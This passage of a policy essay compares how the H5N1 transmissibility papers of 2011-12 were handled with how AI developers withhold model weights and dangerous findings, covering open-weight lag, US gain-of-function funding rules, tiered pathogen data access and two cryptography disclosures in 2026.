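In both fields, release is permanent. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" because people rarely lose access to a technology once it becomes easy to use. They add that access comes in stages. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, which made misuse much less likely. Publishing a method may therefore widen access less than publishing a tool.

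A model that can write a working attack keeps that ability when a better model appears, so its danger falls only if defences improve, even though its weights soon lose commercial value. Secrecy can also do permanent damage if an outbreak begins while health officials lack the data, provided they would have used it in time.

Controversy draws attention to whatever someone is trying to hide. Lewis and colleagues think late attempts at secrecy can backfire for this reason, and report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes how publishing a method for making horsepox led to media coverage that spelled out the method's implications. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model similarly made the model famous and gave two students a reason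 to copy it.

GPT-2's fame led to little visible misuse, and the objection that withholding a model draws attention to it is weaker now. Companies advertise what their new models can do, so an attacker learns little from the weights being unavailable. The objection is stronger when the publicity is about a specific method of attack.

Finally, one group's restraint does little if others do not follow. The two flu teams reached similar results at about the same time, so silence from one would not have kept the idea secret. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, where some researchers agree to hold back and others ignore the agreement and gain an advantage. Influenza researchers paused for a year, but their field was small and had little commercial rivalry. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu among the AI companies that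 have released model weights for anyone to download.

Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should choose the rule they would want everyone to follow. This is right for setting a norm, but it is less helpful to a company that has to plan around competitors who have not accepted the norm, because that company needs to know how long its restraint will make a difference.

### How much time withholding buys

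*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a combined index and the public release of the weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130.

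Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, puts it at about 4.4 months, judging by the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the shorter figures may understate the lag.

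A company that withholds the weights of a leading model probably gains two to six months, and perhaps as many as ten, before anyone can download something equally capable. That is similar to the roughly six months OpenAI gained with GPT-2. Raschka starts counting only when the public can use a model, so a company that keeps its model entirely private gains more time. The delay may also be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill, since these are overall scores. If the company sells access in the meantime, it still has to stop its own customers from misusing the model.

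A few months is probably too little time to develop and stockpile a vaccine, and certainly too little to change how people judge what they read. It is enough time to repair many software flaws, if the company uses the model to find them and tells the software's maintainers. The NSABB's later suggestion to delay publication until countermeasures are ready therefore suits computer security best. Even there, Epoch AI's Firefox result means maintainers would have to get each repair to users soon after publishing it.

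## Who should decide what is withheld, and who may still see it?

Withholding a result for a few months helps only if the people preparing defences can see it in the meantime. The journal editors would consider leaving the methods out of the flu papers only if the scientists and health officials who tracked influenza around the world could still get the full details.

### The sharing scheme of 2012

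After the NSABB's first recommendation, US officials began designing a way to share the details securely with people who had suitable credentials and could use them for public health. When the board asked about progress at its March 2012 meeting, officials said they had not yet found a way but were still looking. In November the board wrote that there was still no procedure for sharing a finding only with selected people who needed it.

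The NSABB did not explain why officials failed, but some difficulties are clear. Somebody had to decide which laboratories qualified, and in which countries, and somebody had to hold the details and answer requests for years. A recipient could also pass on a short list of mutations in one phone call. Three sets of rules probably made the task harder, though it is unclear how much each contributed.

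Freedom-of-information law was one obstacle to sharing the withheld H5N1 details only with selected scientists. Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records, and the agency can refuse only on listed grounds, such as classification. An office that held the unclassified details might have had to defend keeping them secret. Classifying them would have shut out most of the foreign scientists the plan was meant to serve.

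Export controls were another obstacle to sharing the withheld details. US rules largely exempt research results that scientists publish or intend to publish, but details deliberately left out of a paper might lose that exemption. Sending them to a laboratory abroad could then require a licence. The Dutch government's dispute with Fouchier shows that at least one government was ready to apply such rules to flu research.

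International commitments on sharing viruses also mattered. Countries with bird flu outbreaks send samples to laboratories that work with the WHO and expect something in return. Indonesia stopped sending most of its samples in 2007 because it feared foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted a framework that linked sharing viruses to sharing the benefits. Fouchier's team had started from an Indonesian strain. A US list of approved readers that left out scientists from countries that supply samples could have looked like a breach of that bargain. This fits Keim's remark to the senators that some influenza agreements were fragile.

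The NSABB had its own view of who should decide. In November 2012 it recommended leaving most decisions about communication to research institutions, guided by principles that scientists and governments would discuss internationally. It listed four warning signs:

- the work produces a strain that could do substantial harm, for example because it spreads more easily
- the harm could come soon
- vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures are inadequate
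- someone could misuse the information with little extra knowledge or skill

A study did not need to show all four, and the board accepted that each required judgement.

Institutions see the work early, which is an advantage, but neither a university nor an AI company is a disinterested judge of its own work.

### From finished papers to proposals

The board also urged institutions to review projects from the moment researchers conceive them, when there may still be a safer way to answer the same question. The US government was already moving in this direction. On 29 March 2012, during the board's second review, it issued a policy telling agencies to look for dual-use research of concern among the projects they funded. The policy covered 15 dangerous germs and toxins and seven types of experiment.

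In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. HHS ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework under which a panel reviewed the riskiest proposals before the department funded them. A 2024 policy combined the separate rules on dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, an executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ more harmful in specified ways, and called for new rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a June 2025 notice on terminating or suspending such projects.

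New rules replaced the 2024 policy in July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. They ban federal funding for research that has any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). The outcomes include making a germ more transmissible and changing which species it infects. Both 2011 flu studies would probably meet this definition. The question of what to print should seldom arise for federally funded work of this kind, because the government would refuse to fund the experiment.

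Research that could have one of these outcomes may still go ahead after an independent body has reviewed it. That body is supposed to give its recommendation within 90 days. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

Publication is a small part of these rules. Journal editors "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly. But scientists' safety plans can include telling publishers about the work before submitting it, and an agency can set conditions in a grant for how information is handled. Everyone would then know the terms before there was a result to dispute. In 2011, by contrast, Fouchier described his result at a conference before the board saw his paper.

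Scientists have criticised the policy's breadth. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of germs, while this one is based on the potential consequences of the research. The new test catches research that a list would miss, but it is harder to apply because scientists have to guess what it covers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate matters. The American Society for Microbiology objects that stopping whole categories of research will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

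Early review is harder to apply to AI. Both flu teams set out to learn whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, so a reviewer could have seen the danger in the proposal. AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Reviewers could still set conditions before training, such as which tests the developer must run and who hears about the results, but they could not list the dangerous findings in advance.

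### What federal money can control

NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* describes the board as a committee required by statute, with up to 25 voting members. It still gives advice only when the government asks, so it can be legally secure and have little to do. Under the July 2026 policy, the new review body examines risky proposals and makes recommendations to funding agencies before any money is spent. A recommendation at that stage carries more weight than the NSABB's advice to journals did.

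This leverage comes from federal funding. An institution that takes federal money for life-science research must assess all of its research in the field, including privately funded projects, and report the risky projects each year. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report banned research can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring them may count against later grant or contract applications. According to the United States Government policy, stopping such work everywhere would require further legislation.

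Private AI companies are mostly beyond this kind of control because they train their largest models with investors' and customers' money and have little to fear from losing a research grant. The policy also does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign institution, person or country on the government's list of concerns. A company could build a model that designs new germs without breaking these rules, though anyone who used federal money to make such a germ would be covered. The White House will convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

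An advisory body for AI, which the Partnership on AI suggested exploring, would start with even less leverage than the NSABB had. Journals and flu researchers had reasons to listen to a board housed at NIH. Pressure on an AI company would have to come from elsewhere, such as a law, government contract terms or an agreement among companies.

### A third party as custodian

Companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and others showing that AI tools could redesign proteins so that some of these checks missed them. The researchers published their findings but gave the sensitive data and code to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which vets the people who ask for them.

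*Science* had asked for a plan for sharing the flu details in December 2011, and this time there was one. Giving the material to a nonprofit also avoids an earlier problem with the US freedom-of-information law, which applies to federal agencies. It also means the authors do not have to judge requests from their own competitors.

Before publication, the authors and their reviewers had to decide which details were dangerous. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that worked on the study, told a workshop that reviewers' opinions varied widely and tended to follow each person's tolerance for risk (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). The most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, because authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied.

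Requiring every reviewer to agree before a paper's methods are published gives each reviewer a veto. If the NSABB had worked this way in March 2012, its six dissenters could have kept the methods out of Fouchier's paper. Majority voting avoids that, but it lets a board approve publication of something that a third of its members think is dangerous. Which rule is better depends on whether a mistaken release would do more damage than a mistaken refusal, and that varies from paper to paper.

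Evidence often can't settle these disagreements. Diggans pointed out that nobody can make the redesigned proteins in a laboratory to see whether they would be good weapons. He wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and "more formal norms" for deciding which ones are significant. But Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, found that his company's reviewers agreed fairly easily when asked to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. Clear instructions may have helped, but setting aside hypothetical risks also removes much of what people disagree about.

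An arrangement run through journals also covers only people who want to publish in them. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about publications and post their models online. In 2011 the flu teams relied on *Science* and *Nature* to publish their work, which gave the board time to step in.

### Tiers of pathogen data

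*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new biological data by how much it could help an AI model learn to design dangerous germs. Most data would stay open, and access rules would become stricter as the danger rises.

| Tier | Data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with a record of who used what |
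| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains | Screening in advance |

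For the two highest tiers, researchers would work inside a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to the data and take away only results that someone had checked, so the data would never leave. Health researchers already use patients' records this way.

The proposal rests on some early experiments. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left many virus sequences out of the training data, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and it improved. Leaving data out therefore gives limited protection if anyone can download both the model and the missing data. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models can predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that their higher tiers protect. If such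 models become common, they would have to redraw the tiers.

They do not discuss the flu papers, but mutations that help H5N1 spread between mammals look like tier 4 data. A secure environment would have protected these mutations poorly, since a researcher who has seen a handful can remember them. It suits large datasets better, because they are useful mainly for training a model and nobody can memorize them.

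To decide who gets access, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, to write clear rules. The rules would bind privately funded scientists too. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The plan draws on failures of earlier oversight. For example, NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer, and their decisions are hard or impossible to appeal.

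Bloomfield and colleagues also think the body that decides what to withhold should be neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them. The 2012 arrangement would not have met that standard, because NIH had paid for both flu studies and also housed the board that reviewed them. Secure computers powerful enough to train AI models are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

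They would lift the restrictions on data about any germ causing a significant outbreak. This answers part of the public-health objection to redaction, since officials would not have to negotiate for data in an emergency. But supporters of publication in 2012 wanted to recognise a dangerous strain before it caused an outbreak, so flu surveillance laboratories would need standing access.

### Two disclosures in cryptography

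Anthropic handled two sets of cryptographic findings differently within a week. On 30 November 2026 it published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several encryption systems meant to withstand future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude model had found them. Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks before publication, and their group published its own assessment on the same day as Anthropic.

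CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why publication carried little immediate risk. The most important result was a new attack for a quantum computer. Its running time grows much more slowly than experts had expected as one measure of the problem's size increases. But the current US standards keep that measure fixed and gain strength in another way. The new attack needs vastly more computation to break them than the best older attacks, which already need far more than anyone has. The group expects others to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards and to design systems so that they can replace a broken method quickly.

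In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, and they restricted access to the findings. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the newer quantum-resistant standards were unaffected.

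Neither document mentions H5N1, but the December announcement resembles the NSABB's first proposal for the flu papers, which was to publish the conclusions and withhold the methods. This approach is more likely to work here because defenders do not need the method. They can switch to standards that already exist, whereas flu laboratories needed to know the mutations to look for them in samples. Attackers can still learn from the announcement that there is something to find, and can guess roughly where from the advice to switch.

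If the companies' account is right, it made sense to treat the two findings differently. The lattice attack was impractical, and cryptographers needed the details to judge whether to trust the standards everyone is moving to. The December weaknesses concern systems already in use, so time to replace them is valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

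But the public has much less evidence to judge the second case. Anyone can examine the lattice papers, and the outside group explained its reasoning. For the December findings, cryptographers without access have to accept a summary, much as the NSABB's members had to accept the conclusions of their classified briefing. The companies and one government decided together what to withhold, although people all over the world rely on the same cryptography.

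CIRG urged AI companies to share not only their successful attacks but also what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort each attempt took. Companies could give some of this information to vetted cryptographers without publishing a working attack, much as OpenAI gave four research groups early access to GPT-2. The December statement doesn't describe such an arrangement or set a date or condition for publishing the methods once most users have switched.
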